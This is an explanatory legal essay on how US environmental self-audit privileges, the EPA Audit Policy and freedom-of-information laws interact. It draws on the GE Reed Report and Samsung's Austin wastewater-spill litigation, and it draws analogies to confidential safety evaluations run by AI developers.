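# Confidential safety testing at AI developers and freedom-of-information requests: the lesson of environmental self-audits

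## What is a protected self-test, and who can ask to see the results?

An environmental self-audit is a company's voluntary check of its own compliance with environmental, health or safety law. Many US states encourage these checks by keeping the audit report out of court and by forgiving some penalties for violations that the company reports and corrects. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) run comparable tests on their own models, looking for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and lawmakers could protect those results in a similar way. Any such protection has to work alongside the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress enacted in 1966, and state public records laws, which let people ask government agencies for records they hold. Even if a company can withhold its audit report from every litigant, an agency may still hold a copy of the report, or a letter about it,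 that people can request.

### What the company writes down

Texas has had an audit law since 1995. The current version, the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act* (2017), defines an audit as a systematic, voluntary check of whether a facility is complying with its permits and with environmental, health and safety laws. A refinery, for instance, might hire engineers to run a stack test, which measures the pollutants leaving a chimney, and compare the readings with the limits in its permit. The audit report would give the scope of the work, the findings and the recommendations. The supporting papers would include interviews with employees, field notes, photographs, laboratory analyses, and a plan for correcting any problems the engineers found.

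The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental regulator, says in *A Guide to the Texas Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act* (2013) that a stack test can belong to a protected audit only if no law, permit or enforcement order already required it. TCEQ says it wants voluntary tests because an ordinary inspection would miss many of the violations that companies disclose, since finding them takes expensive sampling or slow reviews of data. *Environmental audit privilege and immunity*, from Michigan's environment department (EGLE), describes a broader kind of audit, which may look for potential hazards as well as breaches of the law.

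In AI, an internal evaluation is a test that a developer runs on its own model for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour or weak safeguards. It usually measures a property of the model rather than compliance with a statute, so it resembles Michigan's search for hazards more than a check against a permit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives two typical questions, which are whether the model has dangerous capabilities and whether its classifiers (filters that screen for harmful material) still block that material when someone tries to get round them.

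These tests often happen well before the public hears of a model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. That model had advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack. To test for such abilities, a developer might instruct a model to break into a mock computer network. A full record would include the model version, the tasks and tools the testers gave it, a log of each step it took, its score, and the testers' judgement of how serious the result was. Gomez and colleagues add incident records, staff interviews and monitoring data to the material an internal auditor might want. Unlike most laboratory analyses of chimney gas, some of this material is itself hazardous, since a complete log of a successful break-in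 also serves as instructions for one.

Some of this writing is no longer voluntary. Maheshwari and colleagues point to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all call for reports on the risks of models that developers use internally. Whether a report is voluntary would matter under a rule like the Texas one, which gives no privilege to a document that a regulator requires a company to keep or submit.

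### Four kinds of protection

People often use "confidential" for four different legal protections, one of which does not involve secrecy. A single Texas statute provides all four.

An audit privilege is a rule of evidence. In Texas, with some exceptions, parties to a civil lawsuit or an administrative proceeding cannot use the privileged parts of an audit report as evidence or obtain them through discovery, the exchange of documents before trial. No one can compel the auditors to testify about those parts, although an auditor who saw a violation take place may describe what happened. The privilege binds litigants, judges and hearing officers, and state inspectors may not ask for the report during an inspection. It does not cover criminal cases or bind the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A newspaper that asks an agency for a document is not seeking evidence for a trial, so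 this kind of privilege does not by itself settle the request. Michigan's environment department uses the word more broadly, describing privileged information as closed to state and local agencies and to the public.

Immunity limits the penalties that state enforcement officials can impose, but it makes nothing secret. A Texas company that promptly reports a violation from its audit, and then corrects it, can avoid civil and administrative fines, though TCEQ may still seek a court order to make it comply. Qualifying for immunity also adds to the public record. The company must in most cases notify TCEQ by letter before the audit begins, and must later send a disclosure of violation, a letter describing the violation, its dates and the plan for correcting it. TCEQ treats both letters as public documents, even if the company has marked them confidential.

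A Texas company can show its audit report to a lender, an insurer or a state official under a confidentiality agreement and keep the privilege, and anyone who breaks the agreement owes damages. Such an agreement is harder for a government agency because it must also obey a records law. Staff at the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality return audit reports marked confidential unless an agreement is already in place. The agency's reasons are that confidential papers are hard to keep separate in an office that answers public information requests, and that officials face penalties for releasing the wrong ones.

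Only an exemption from a records law deals directly with a request from the public, because it governs what an agency's records staff may or must withhold. In Texas, an audit report that a company gives to a state agency under a claim of confidentiality is exempt from the state's public information act. According to TCEQ, an employee who knowingly releases the report risks a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in jail. The exemption applies only to the state's own agencies. If the company gives the same report to the EPA, it loses the Texas privilege, and the EPA must answer requests under federal law. *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (Barczewski, 2024), a legal overview for Congress, lists nine federal exemptions. They allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to, although other laws forbid the release of some information.

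### How a request works

FOIA opens agency records to "any person". The Department of Justice's guide to the act cites court rulings that the phrase covers corporations and non-citizens, so a rival company can ask for an AI developer's test results as easily as a reporter can.

The agency must then make reasonable efforts to search. The statutory text reproduced by the Department of the Interior defines searching as reviewing records, by hand or by machine, to find the ones that match the request. The agency generally has 20 working days to decide. FOIA Wiki's *FOIA Basics* warns that most answers take much longer and large requests frequently take months or years.

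Since 2016, the act has allowed an agency to withhold an exempt record only if it has reason to foresee harm from release or another law forbids release. If the agency cannot release the whole record, it must consider releasing part of it. The EPA tells its staff to ask of each document, "What can I release?" For an AI evaluation, this could mean releasing the date, model name and overall finding while blacking out the method.

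A requester who is refused has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency and can then sue in federal district court, where a judge may order the agency to release records it wrongly withheld. Agencies commonly defend themselves with sworn declarations and a Vaughn index, which lists the withheld documents and the exemption claimed for each. The Department of Justice cites a 2010 case in which the Drug Enforcement Administration won on that basis. Even a requester who loses may learn from the index that a particular test report exists.

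FOIA does not cover state and local governments, and the states have passed their own access laws, as the National Archives' *FOIA Resources* page explains. If TCEQ and the EPA both hold an audit report, a reporter has to file a separate request with each agency under a different statute, and the agencies may respond differently.

### Whose files the law reaches

FOIA gives no access to a private company's own files. The Census Bureau's *FOIA Request Process FAQs* list private businesses among those whose records the act does not cover, along with Congress, the federal courts and private individuals. The act applies only to "agency records", which are documents that an agency created or obtained and that it controls at the time of the request.

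A document can be an agency record even if someone outside the agency wrote it. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Justice Department had received copies of district court tax decisions as a party to the cases, and the Supreme Court held that it had to supply them. By the same logic, a company's test report can become an agency record once an agency obtains and controls a copy.

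In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act covers records an agency has obtained, "and not … records which merely could have been obtained", so the right to demand a document does not bring it under the act. A federal appeals court applied that rule in 2018 to papers the Forest Service could have obtained from a contractor just by asking. So if a regulator has the power to inspect an AI developer's evaluations but never takes copies, it has no evaluations to release.

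Control is harder to judge than possession. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many FOIA cases, weighs four things: whether the document's creator meant to keep control of it, whether the agency can use and dispose of it freely, how far agency staff have read or relied on it, and how fully they have made it part of the agency's files. Courts have reached different results on documents that come with restrictions. In 1990 a court treated submissions to the Food and Drug Administration as agency records even though a regulation let the companies withdraw them. In 1992 another judge decided that a Canadian report on an air crash was not an agency record, even though US investigators had a copy, because an international convention restricted its circulation.

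FOIA does cover some records held outside the government. It applies to records that a contractor stores on an agency's behalf for records management, and one appeals court extended it to a contractor's data tapes because the agency had supervised the work so closely. Neither exception applies to an ordinary company testing its own product.

### One report in three places

In 1975, for example, General Electric (GE) finished an internal study of the nuclear reactors it sold. The Reed Report, named after its principal author, was candid self-criticism meant to improve the product, not to check compliance with any rule. In that respect it was closer to an AI developer's internal evaluation than to most environmental audits.

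FOIA did not cover GE's own copy, even after government staff had read it. In February 1976, two Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff members reviewed a copy in GE's Washington offices and concluded that it raised no new safety concerns, according to the agency's later account, enclosed in Adensam's *Transmittal of Information on Petition Filed Under 10 CFR 2.206* (1990). Reading a report on the company's premises does not amount to obtaining it, but any notes the two officials made for the agency would have been subject to FOIA.

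If GE's outside lawyers had kept a second copy, FOIA would not have covered that one either, since courts have held that the act does not apply to law firms. A litigant might have tried to get it through discovery, where the lawyers could have raised whatever privilege applied. A member of the public with no lawsuit would have had no way to demand it.

The third copy went to the government. In January 1979, during a licensing case over the proposed Black Fox reactors in Oklahoma, a board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered GE to provide the report in confidence. Once the government had a copy, people could request it under FOIA. The board had already denied five requests when a man in Illinois asked for the report, and the NRC (1980) refused him too, citing the exemption for confidential commercial information. By then the board had asked the Commission whether it should return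 the report to GE. Under the present test, which depends on whether the agency controls a record at the time of the request, returning its only copy would prevent later requesters from getting the report through FOIA.

The Commission decided instead to make the report public. GE sued to stop it, and the NRC (1981) told a later requester that a federal court had barred release while the case continued. In December 1984 an appeals court found that the agency's decision to disclose the report had apparently violated neither FOIA nor the agency's own rules, according to the summary in ELR's *General Elec. Co. v. NRC* (1984). The court also held that the report had become an agency record because the agency used it in the licensing proceedings, regardless of what GE intended when its engineers wrote it. GE released the report itself at a press conference on July 24, 1987, and gave the NRC copies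 to answer the pending requests.

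## How does US environmental law protect a voluntary audit?

In the 1980s, a US company took a legal risk by auditing its own environmental compliance. *Privilege by Design* (Hester, 2022) recounts that environmental rules were growing more complex and prosecutors were bringing more criminal cases. A thorough audit would probably find violations, and the report would show that the company knew about them, which could help turn a civil violation into a felony. A paper from the Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC) warned that an audit could act as "a road map for prosecutors".

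### How the state laws spread

Supporters of an audit privilege nearly got laws passed in Arizona in 1989 and Colorado in 1990, despite the EPA's objections. Their best-known example came from Colorado, where the Coors brewing company studied the fumes from its own plant, found far more pollution than it had assumed, and reported the result to the state. In 1993 the state health department fined Coors about $1 million.

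In July of that year, Oregon passed the first state law creating a privilege for a company's voluntary self-evaluation. Less than four years later, nineteen states had such a law, according to *The Fine Print of State Environmental Audit Privileges* (Stensvaag, 1997). Oregon's law protected the audit report but offered no relief from penalties. Colorado's 1994 law added immunity. *EPA's Audit Policy and State Audit-Privilege Laws* (Grayson and Riewer, 1997) traces the Indiana and Kentucky laws to Oregon's text, while Michigan, Idaho and Texas adopted immunity at least as broad as Colorado's.

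In 1996, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of state legislators and companies that drafts model laws, approved the *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act*. At least a dozen states had already passed audit laws by then. ALEC's model goes further than most of the statutes now in force. Its privilege covers criminal cases as well as civil ones. If the police seize an audit report under a search warrant, they must seal it and file it with the court, and they may not read it unless the court orders disclosure or the company has given up the privilege. ALEC's board approved the bill again in 2013 and 2017.

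About 30 states now have a privilege, an immunity or both. The National Law Review's *Louisiana 31st State in Union With an Environmental Audit Privilege Law* (2021) adds Louisiana to an EPA list of five states with only a privilege, four with only immunity and 21 with both. Hester counts 27 states with statutes, of which New Jersey and Rhode Island offer only immunity. Before Louisiana joined, the EPA list therefore had 26 states with a privilege, and Hester's count had 25. Nineteen other states have only agency policies, and Oklahoma has an agency rule.

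Idaho, Illinois, Montana and New Hampshire passed audit privilege laws but later repealed them or let them expire. Under Louisiana law, the state's environmental agency keeps a self-audit confidential only until it makes a final decision on the case, and for no more than two years.

### The Texas act, step by step

To qualify for immunity, a refinery that plans a voluntary stack test must first send TCEQ a letter called a notice of audit. The notice must identify the facility, the scope of the audit, and the date and time it will begin. Immunity does not cover violations outside that scope. A refinery that wants only the privilege can skip the notice, in which case TCEQ may never learn that the audit took place.

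The refinery then has six months to finish, unless TCEQ approves an extension before the deadline. This makes it hard for a company to declare itself under permanent audit and claim protection for everything it writes. Since 2013 the act has let prospective buyers audit a facility before the purchase without giving notice or meeting the six-month limit, but they must report any violations within 45 days after the sale closes to obtain immunity.

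Supporting papers such as field notes count as part of the audit report if the auditors gathered them mainly for the audit. Each document in the report should carry the label "COMPLIANCE REPORT: PRIVILEGED DOCUMENT", but the company does not lose the privilege if the label is missing. If someone challenges the privilege in court, the company has to show that it applies.

The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Nonprivileged Materials* (2017) excludes three kinds of information from the privilege: information that a regulator requires the company to collect, keep or report; information that an agency gets from its own observation, sampling or monitoring; and information from a source that had no part in preparing the audit report. For example, if the refinery's permit already requires a continuous monitor on the chimney, the readings remain available to the state even if the auditors copy them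 into their report. The refinery's neighbours can also use air samples they took themselves.

A company can lose the privilege for any part of its audit report that shows a violation if it did not promptly start correcting the violation and continue with reasonable diligence. It can also lose the privilege if it claimed it for a fraudulent purpose. In either case, a judge or hearing officer may read the report in private and order the release. A company that knowingly claims the privilege for unprotected material risks a fine of up to $10,000.

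The other common way to lose the privilege is to share the report carelessly. The refinery can show the report without a confidentiality agreement to a prospective buyer, or to its employees, lawyers and contractors so that they can fix a problem. Prosecutors can use the report in a criminal case without ending the privilege in civil ones. State regulators may review audit information that another law requires the company to make available, but they generally cannot use it, or evidence derived from it, to impose civil penalties. If another law might force the agency to release that information to the public, the agency must warn the company before obtaining it.

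Immunity has stricter conditions. The refinery must report the violation promptly by certified mail, before the state detects it or opens an investigation. It must also correct the violation and cooperate with any inquiry. The violation must not have caused injury or an imminent and substantial risk of injury. Texas gives no immunity for violations that were intentional or reckless, or that gave the company a clear advantage over competitors. It also gives none to a company that has repeatedly committed significant violations without trying to comply.

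TCEQ also requires the company's disclosure letter to state that a violation occurred and to cite the rule or permit term violated. It does not accept reports of a "potential" violation. The company therefore makes a detailed admission in a public letter in return for relief from the fine. Many companies accept these terms. According to Hester, TCEQ received 2,421 notices of audit and 839 disclosures of violation in 2019.

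### Michigan, Wyoming and Minnesota

Michigan has stricter labeling rules than Texas. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Natural Resources and Environmental Protection Act* (1994), as amended, a document is part of an audit report only if it is labeled "environmental audit report: privileged document" when it is created. An engineer who writes a candid memo and labels it a week later may have left it unprotected, while in Texas the delay would make no difference. Michigan also excludes maintenance records for machinery and equipment, which can show when a company knew that a part was failing.

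Michigan officials who want an audit report must send a written request by certified mail or serve a subpoena. The company has 30 business days to object, and loses the privilege if it does not. If it does object, the officials can ask a court to decide, and the court must schedule a private hearing within 45 days. If the judge rules against the company and the company appeals, the material becomes open during the appeal unless the judge specifically keeps it sealed.

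The Michigan law also requires the state environment department to keep a database of voluntary disclosures and publish an annual report on their number, the general types of violation and the time companies needed to comply. From the report, the public could learn, for example, that companies often miss a certain kind of deadline, but not which companies do.

Wyoming's law, in the text published by the legal research service Counsel Stack, relies more on a judge. The hearing is closed to the public, but all parties to the case may attend, and they get a reasonable chance to read the disputed documents and challenge the privilege. They must keep what they learn confidential. The transcript is sealed and is not a public record until the court discloses its contents.

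A Wyoming judge must order disclosure on much the same grounds as a Texas judge, and also if the report shows a substantial threat to public health or the environment, or damage to property outside the facility. This additional ground ends the privilege for the relevant part of the report even if the company has acted promptly. In Texas, by contrast, a company that finds a serious danger and works diligently to remove it can keep the report privileged, although it may not qualify for immunity.

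In Minnesota, once a company reports its audit findings to the state, the state may not request, inspect or seize the full audit report, the drafts, the auditor's notes or the company's internal papers about the audit (Minnesota Statutes, *Access to Documents*, 2007). Those papers are also privileged against everyone else. The protection lasts only while the company keeps the commitments it made under the programme. Grayson and Riewer add that a company that corrected its violations on time could display a "Green Star" emblem at the facility for two years.

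The Minnesota protection mostly covers the auditors' reasoning and the company's internal discussion. The state can still demand monitoring, testing and sampling data related to a suspected violation, and information about spills, even if these appear only in the audit papers. It can also seek any information it needs to deal with an imminent and substantial danger, a continuing violation or a suspected crime.

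### What happens in federal court

Congress has not created an audit privilege, so a company facing a federal claim has to persuade a judge to recognise one. Companies usually invoke the self-evaluative privilege, which some judges developed on the theory that forced disclosure would discourage organisations from examining themselves honestly. Unlike the attorney-client privilege, it does not require a lawyer's involvement. Lawyers can protect some audit material in other ways, but Grayson and Riewer point out that the attorney-client privilege usually does not protect the underlying facts, and that the protection for lawyers' working papers covers only material prepared in anticipation of litigation.

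Courts have seldom let the self-evaluative privilege block the government. *Reichhold Chemicals v. Textron*, a 1994 Florida case that Grayson and Riewer cite among the decisions on applying the privilege to environmental audits, was a dispute between private companies. In *United States v. Dexter Corp.* (1990), a federal court in Connecticut refused to apply a privilege because it would impede the EPA's enforcement of the Clean Water Act. According to the EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), federal courts had by then unanimously refused to recognise an audit privilege in government investigations.

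A state privilege does not necessarily protect an audit in federal court. Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, federal courts apply state privilege law to civil claims governed by state law, and federal common law to federal claims. The Texas privilege could therefore apply if the refinery's neighbours sued it in federal court under Texas nuisance law, but probably not if they sued under the federal Clean Air Act. Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits* describes a Clean Air Act suit in which the defendants claimed the Texas privilege for emissions test reports and parts of their permit documents. The court accepted that the privilege existed in state law but found no federal equivalent, relying heavily on the EPA's opposition.

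Hester, who has worked on environmental audits and privilege disputes, thinks federal courts should now recognise a limited privilege for audits. He relies on *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for conversations between psychotherapists and patients. The Court noted that all fifty states protected those conversations. It also reasoned that many of them would never take place without a privilege, so courts would gain little evidence by refusing one. Hester argues that the same reasoning applies to audits, and that 46 states already protect them in some form.

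The comparison is weaker than it looks, because many of the 46 states only have a policy of reducing penalties, which is not a privilege. Only about half the states keep audit reports out of evidence. The therapy argument also applies imperfectly to audits. Even without secrecy, a company has reasons to audit, because it can fix a violation before an inspector finds it. Hester concedes that it is extremely difficult to prove how much compliance information would not exist without a privilege.

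### The EPA's alternative

The EPA offers companies lower penalties instead of secrecy. It has had an auditing policy since 1986 and issued the current version, the Audit Policy, in 2000. The policy divides a civil penalty into two parts. One part recovers the economic benefit, the money the company gained by not complying. The rest is the gravity-based penalty, which punishes the company based on the seriousness of its conduct.

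The EPA sets nine conditions:

1. The company found the violation through an audit or a systematic programme for managing compliance.
2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that a law, permit or order required.
3. It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovering that a violation had or may have occurred.
4. It came forward before the government began an inspection or investigation, a citizens' group gave notice of a lawsuit, or a whistleblower reported the problem.
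5. It corrected the violation, usually within 60 days, and remedied any harm.
6. It agreed in writing to take steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or consent agreement.
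9. The company cooperated and gave the EPA the information it needed to apply the policy.

A company that meets all nine conditions pays no gravity-based penalty. If it meets all except the first, the EPA cuts that penalty by 75 percent. Suppose a violation would normally bring a gravity-based penalty of $100,000 and the company saved $20,000 by not complying. The company would owe at most $20,000 if it met all nine conditions, and up to $45,000 if it missed only the first. The EPA can also waive the penalty for economic benefit if the amount is insignificant. It will generally not recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the last eight conditions and acts in good faith, but it may still recommend charges against individuals.

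In the policy, the EPA also promises not to request or use an audit report to start a civil or criminal investigation, and its inspectors will not ask for one during routine visits. But if the agency has independent reason to believe a violation occurred, it may seek any relevant information, including the report. It may also request the report to decide whether a company qualifies for lower penalties, if it needs the information and cannot readily get it elsewhere. A company that discloses a possible crime should expect to hand over the part of the report that revealed it.

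These promises are guidance that a company cannot enforce in court. Even so, more than 10,000 entities used the policy to disclose violations at nearly 28,000 facilities between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA (2021). More than half of the violations concerned reporting duties under one law, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, so the total reflects late or missing paperwork more than dangerous pollution. Since 2015 an online system has automatically confirmed relief for certain minor violations. For other violations, Hester explains, the company receives only an acknowledgement and may not learn whether the EPA accepts its claim unless the agency later brings an enforcement action.

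### The dispute over state privilege

The EPA encourages audits but has firmly opposed state laws that make them privileged. In its 2000 policy, it argued that a privilege hides evidence of wrongdoing and can prevent a state from investigating even the most serious violations. An audit report may explain what caused a leak, how far the damage spread and how to prevent another, but under a privilege, neighbors who were harmed could not get that information from the report. The agency also objected to immunity laws, which it said stop states from imposing penalties that match the seriousness of a violation.

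Supporters reply that much of this evidence would not exist if companies feared to write it down. They cite a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, in which 20 percent of the companies that did not audit said their main reason was fear that the government would use the results against them. Twelve percent of firms said regulators had already used their voluntarily provided audit results in enforcement. According to Hester, officials in Texas and Colorado also defended their states' laws before a Senate subcommittee in 1996. Hester sees no sign that the laws have weakened enforcement.

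The EPA used the same survey to support its own approach. More than half of the respondents said they would expand their auditing in exchange for lower penalties, which the EPA could offer without keeping audits secret. Stoner and Miller (1999), who both worked for the agency, add in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws...* that the EPA had used audits in enforcement in only a few cases. This weakens the claim that companies faced a large risk. But a company deciding whether to audit also has to consider what a future administration might do, and lower federal penalties would not stop a private plaintiff from using the report.

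A case from workplace safety shows why companies distrust a promise they cannot enforce. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had a policy on self-audits similar to the EPA's. In 2010 it sought up to $3 million in fines from BP over violations at an Ohio refinery, which it had identified using BP's own audits. As Hester recounts, an administrative law judge later called this a "blatant contravention" of OSHA's policy, but the case went ahead with reduced fines.

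The EPA could press states to change their audit laws because states need its approval to run many federal environmental programmes. In its principles for reviewing state audit laws, the EPA said that federal law required those states to keep the power to seek court orders and to impose civil and criminal penalties. It advised them to encourage audits through policies instead of statutory immunity. In 1996 it gave Michigan and Idaho only interim approval to run an air permit programme, and told both to revise their audit laws to get full approval. Critics called this "delegation blackmail". A committee of the US House of Representatives urged the EPA to let the states try out their laws.

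Texas negotiated, and in 1997 its legislature removed the references to criminal cases from the privilege and the immunity. It also denied immunity for violations that posed an imminent and substantial risk of injury, and removed federal agencies from the list of bodies that could receive an audit report under a confidentiality agreement without ending the privilege. A Texas company can report a violation to the EPA and seek a lower federal penalty, but because of this last change, it loses its state privilege if it gives the EPA the audit report on request.

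## How do records of protected audits reach the public anyway?

An audit privilege covers the audit report, but a company that checks its own compliance usually leaves other records with the government. It reports violations to claim immunity, files the monitoring data its permits require, and sometimes gives a regulator the audit report itself to help with an investigation. Regulators also collect their own evidence. A lawsuit over a wastewater spill in Austin, Texas, involves most of these records. The court has to decide whether a reporter can see two studies the company considers privileged.

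### Two reports on a damaged stream

On January 14, 2022, Samsung discovered a leak that had started around September 30 in a sump, a pit that collects liquid waste, beneath its semiconductor plant in northeast Austin. TCEQ's *Executive Summary* (2024), part of the state regulator's enforcement file on the plant, puts the discharge at about 763,000 gallons of diluted acidic wastewater. The wastewater flowed into a stormwater pond, and some of it continued about a mile and a half down a tributary of Harris Branch Creek.

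Samsung called TCEQ that evening, repaired the leak and hired the consulting firm Arcadis to help investigate. Arcadis produced an "Acid Wastewater Release Ecological Assessment Report" in February and an "Ecological Stream Surveys Report" in May. In a brief to a Texas appeals court, Samsung Austin Semiconductor (2025) says that TCEQ never ordered this work, although the agency asked for the results. In early March 2022, Samsung emailed TCEQ the February report and a draft of the May one.

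TCEQ completed its own investigation report on May 17 and attached both documents. On June 6, Samsung wrote to the agency, saying the documents were confidential. Nine days later, a reporter requested them.

### From the agency to the courts

A Texas agency usually cannot withhold a record without asking the state attorney general for a ruling. It has ten business days to ask, and a company whose documents are at stake may submit arguments. When TCEQ asked for a ruling on the two Arcadis reports, Samsung argued that they were confidential audit reports, which section 552.125 of the Texas Government Code exempts from the public information act. The attorney general decided that the reports did not qualify and that TCEQ had to release both. The trial court cited this letter ruling as OR2022-26889, while Samsung's brief cites it as OR2022-26880.

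Samsung sued the attorney general and TCEQ, and the court temporarily barred the agency from releasing the reports, an order the two sides extended several times. They then asked the judge to decide without a trial whether the work was a systematic voluntary assessment of compliance and whether Samsung had given it to TCEQ under a claim of confidentiality. On May 1, 2025, a Travis County district court ruled for the attorney general and told TCEQ and Samsung to follow the letter ruling. The court gave no reasons in its order, so Samsung may have lost on one question or both.

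Samsung appealed to the state's Fifteenth Court of Appeals and filed its brief on December 2, 2025. At least one legal website wrongly presents that brief as the court's opinion. Searches found no 2026 ruling from the appeals court and no brief from the state, so the state's arguments are available only as Samsung quotes them to rebut them.

When Samsung filed its brief, the order barring release was still in force, almost three and a half years after the reporter's request. The attorney general and the trial court had both decided in favour of release.

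An agency's delay can also lead to disclosure. In 2019, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked TCEQ for records, and the agency wanted to withhold some of them as internal deliberations. The attorney general ruled that TCEQ had missed the ten-day deadline and had to release everything. According to the public radio station KTTZ (2026), the attorney general's office later disavowed its decision, but a trial court and an appeals court still sided with the Sierra Club.

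The Texas Supreme Court then found that TCEQ had complied with the law. *Texas Supreme Court Clarifies Public Information Act Deadlines*, a commentary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, warns companies that a missed deadline can decide whether a confidentiality claim succeeds. The case has gone back to the trial court, which must now decide whether the documents are protected deliberations. TCEQ had told the Sierra Club that a ruling from the attorney general could take up to 60 days, according to the opinion reproduced on FindLaw, but the parties were still in court nearly seven years later.

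A missed deadline is probably less likely to expose an audit report than an agency's internal memo. Under the Texas Public Information Act, an agency that is too late in asking the attorney general for permission to withhold a record must release it unless there is a compelling reason not to. The attorney general has traditionally accepted confidentiality under another law, such as the audit act, as a compelling reason.

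### Was the study voluntary?

The Texas audit act protects only a "voluntary" assessment but does not define the word. It does not protect information that a regulator requires. TCEQ's spill rules require the responsible company to notify the agency within 24 hours, contain the spill and begin "reasonable response actions". Within 30 working days, the company must also send written information describing the spill and supporting the adequacy of its response.

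The attorney general argued that the Arcadis study was part of this response. The spill had prompted the investigation, which looked for the probable cause and for ways to prevent another leak. The attorney general accepted that Samsung might not have had to produce these exact reports, but said "they were required to do something like this".

Samsung replied that "voluntary" means "not required", and that no rule required it to hire a consultant or study the stream. TCEQ could have ordered further reports but did not. On February 10, the agency confirmed that Samsung's daily updates had satisfied its final reporting duty, but Samsung and Arcadis kept monitoring the area for another two years. Samsung also pointed out that the audit act allows an audit report to include a plan for preventing future violations. On that view, wanting to prevent another spill cannot make a report compulsory.

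Samsung has the better argument about the ordinary meaning of the word. If a general duty to respond made every response compulsory, a company that did more than the minimum after an accident could never keep the extra work privileged. But the spill rules require more than Samsung suggests. The first notice to TCEQ must describe, as far as the company knows, the extent of any harm to the environment. An ecological survey of the stream helps the company describe that harm and later show that its response was adequate.

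The dates may also matter. According to TCEQ's enforcement file, outside experts completed a first ecological assessment on January 28 and a second on April 14, and these are apparently the studies behind the two Arcadis reports. Samsung still had a reporting duty when the first was finished, but the second came two months after TCEQ said that duty was over. The trial court treated the two studies alike, but a court could find that the first was required and the second was voluntary.

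In the same file, TCEQ lists both assessments among Samsung's corrective measures and includes $10,000 for each in the estimated cost of compliance. The agency reduced the basic penalty for the spills by about 25 percent because Samsung had completed its corrective measures before the formal notice of enforcement. This suggests that TCEQ saw the assessments as part of the spill response, but they may still have been voluntary, since an agency can also give credit for work that no rule required.

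Samsung has two other difficulties, which its brief hardly addresses. First, the act protects assessments of *compliance* with environmental law, whereas a survey of a stream mainly measures damage. The same objection would apply to an AI developer's test for dangerous abilities. Second, the act limits audits to six months. Samsung stresses that its study lasted two years, which helps to show that the study went beyond what the spill rules required but makes it look less like an audit under the act. However, both disputed reports date from the first six months.

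### Did Samsung claim confidentiality?

In Texas, the privilege ends if the company expressly waives it, but giving the audit report to an agency under a "claim of confidentiality" is not a waiver (Public.Law, *Tex. Health & Safety Code Section 1101.103*). The act does not specify the form of the claim or when the company must make it.

Samsung says it made the claim in several ways. In its March email, it warned that the message might contain privileged and confidential information and prohibited unauthorised distribution. The draft carried a "DRAFT" watermark on every page and the words "Draft for Internal and Client Review". The attorney general acknowledged that the reports had some confidentiality markings throughout. Samsung repeated the claim in its letter of June 6, before anyone had asked for the documents.

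The attorney general replied that the June letter came too late because Samsung had not sent it with the reports. News of the spill was also already widespread. And TCEQ had not understood the reports to be confidential. If it had, it would have followed its usual policy and returned them to Samsung instead of filing them.

The argument about publicity is weak, since people can know that a spill happened without knowing what a consultant found in the stream. The statute also supports Samsung on timing. Samsung cites a separate Texas air pollution law that protects secret manufacturing processes only if the company identifies the information as confidential "when submitted". The legislature could have put the same condition in the audit act but did not.

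Samsung's email warning is less convincing because the company itself calls it standard confidentiality language, and many businesses attach similar wording to every message. A draft label shows that a document is unfinished, but it does not identify a privileged audit. Still, the legislature evidently expected that some unlabelled reports would be confidential, because the act gives officials a defence if they release an audit report through a clerical error because it lacked a clear label, unless they knew or should have known that it was privileged.

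Under its policy, TCEQ would probably have sent the reports back if Samsung had clearly marked them as privileged audits. The reporter would then have had nothing to request, and TCEQ would have had to finish its investigation without the reports. Samsung argues that the policy is improper because the audit act forbids agencies to adopt rules or conditions that defeat the act's purpose. If the appeals court agreed, TCEQ might have to accept confidential reports and protect them, and companies would have less reason to withhold them.

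### What the public could learn without the reports

The main facts of the spill are public, whatever the appeals court decides about the Arcadis reports. In *Discharge of acidic waste into tributary of Harris Branch Creek*, Coyne (2022) told Austin's mayor and council that city staff had surveyed the area on January 18 and 19 and found rust-coloured staining along the tributary and the remains of dead aquatic animals. Staff found almost nothing still alive in the affected stretch, but aquatic life in the main creek was healthy.

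The city took no part in the Arcadis study, so the city's own findings remained available even if the Arcadis reports were privileged. Those findings also gave residents an account of the damage from someone other than the company. The city took more than a dozen water samples from the tributary over the following months.

Independent sampling has limits, however. TCEQ alerted the city on January 18, four days after Samsung had found the leak. By the next day, the tributary's acidity was close to normal, and the city could not tell how much waste had entered it. Coyne's figures for the length and volume of the discharge came from TCEQ's notification, and the reading that showed how acidic the tributary had been came from Samsung. The leak had gone unnoticed for more than three months, so some of the most important evidence could come only from the company. An agency investigating an AI model's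 behaviour after an incident could have a similar problem if only the developer had kept the logs.

TCEQ also found Samsung at fault in its investigation report, as the Austin television station KVUE reported. Community Impact's *State agency weighs penalty for Samsung wastewater spill* (2022) quoted the investigator's conclusion that the discharge had killed aquatic species and stained the creek bed. It also quoted a Samsung spokeswoman, who said on June 22 that the company had been "completely transparent with the TCEQ". By then, Samsung had told the agency that the Arcadis reports were confidential.

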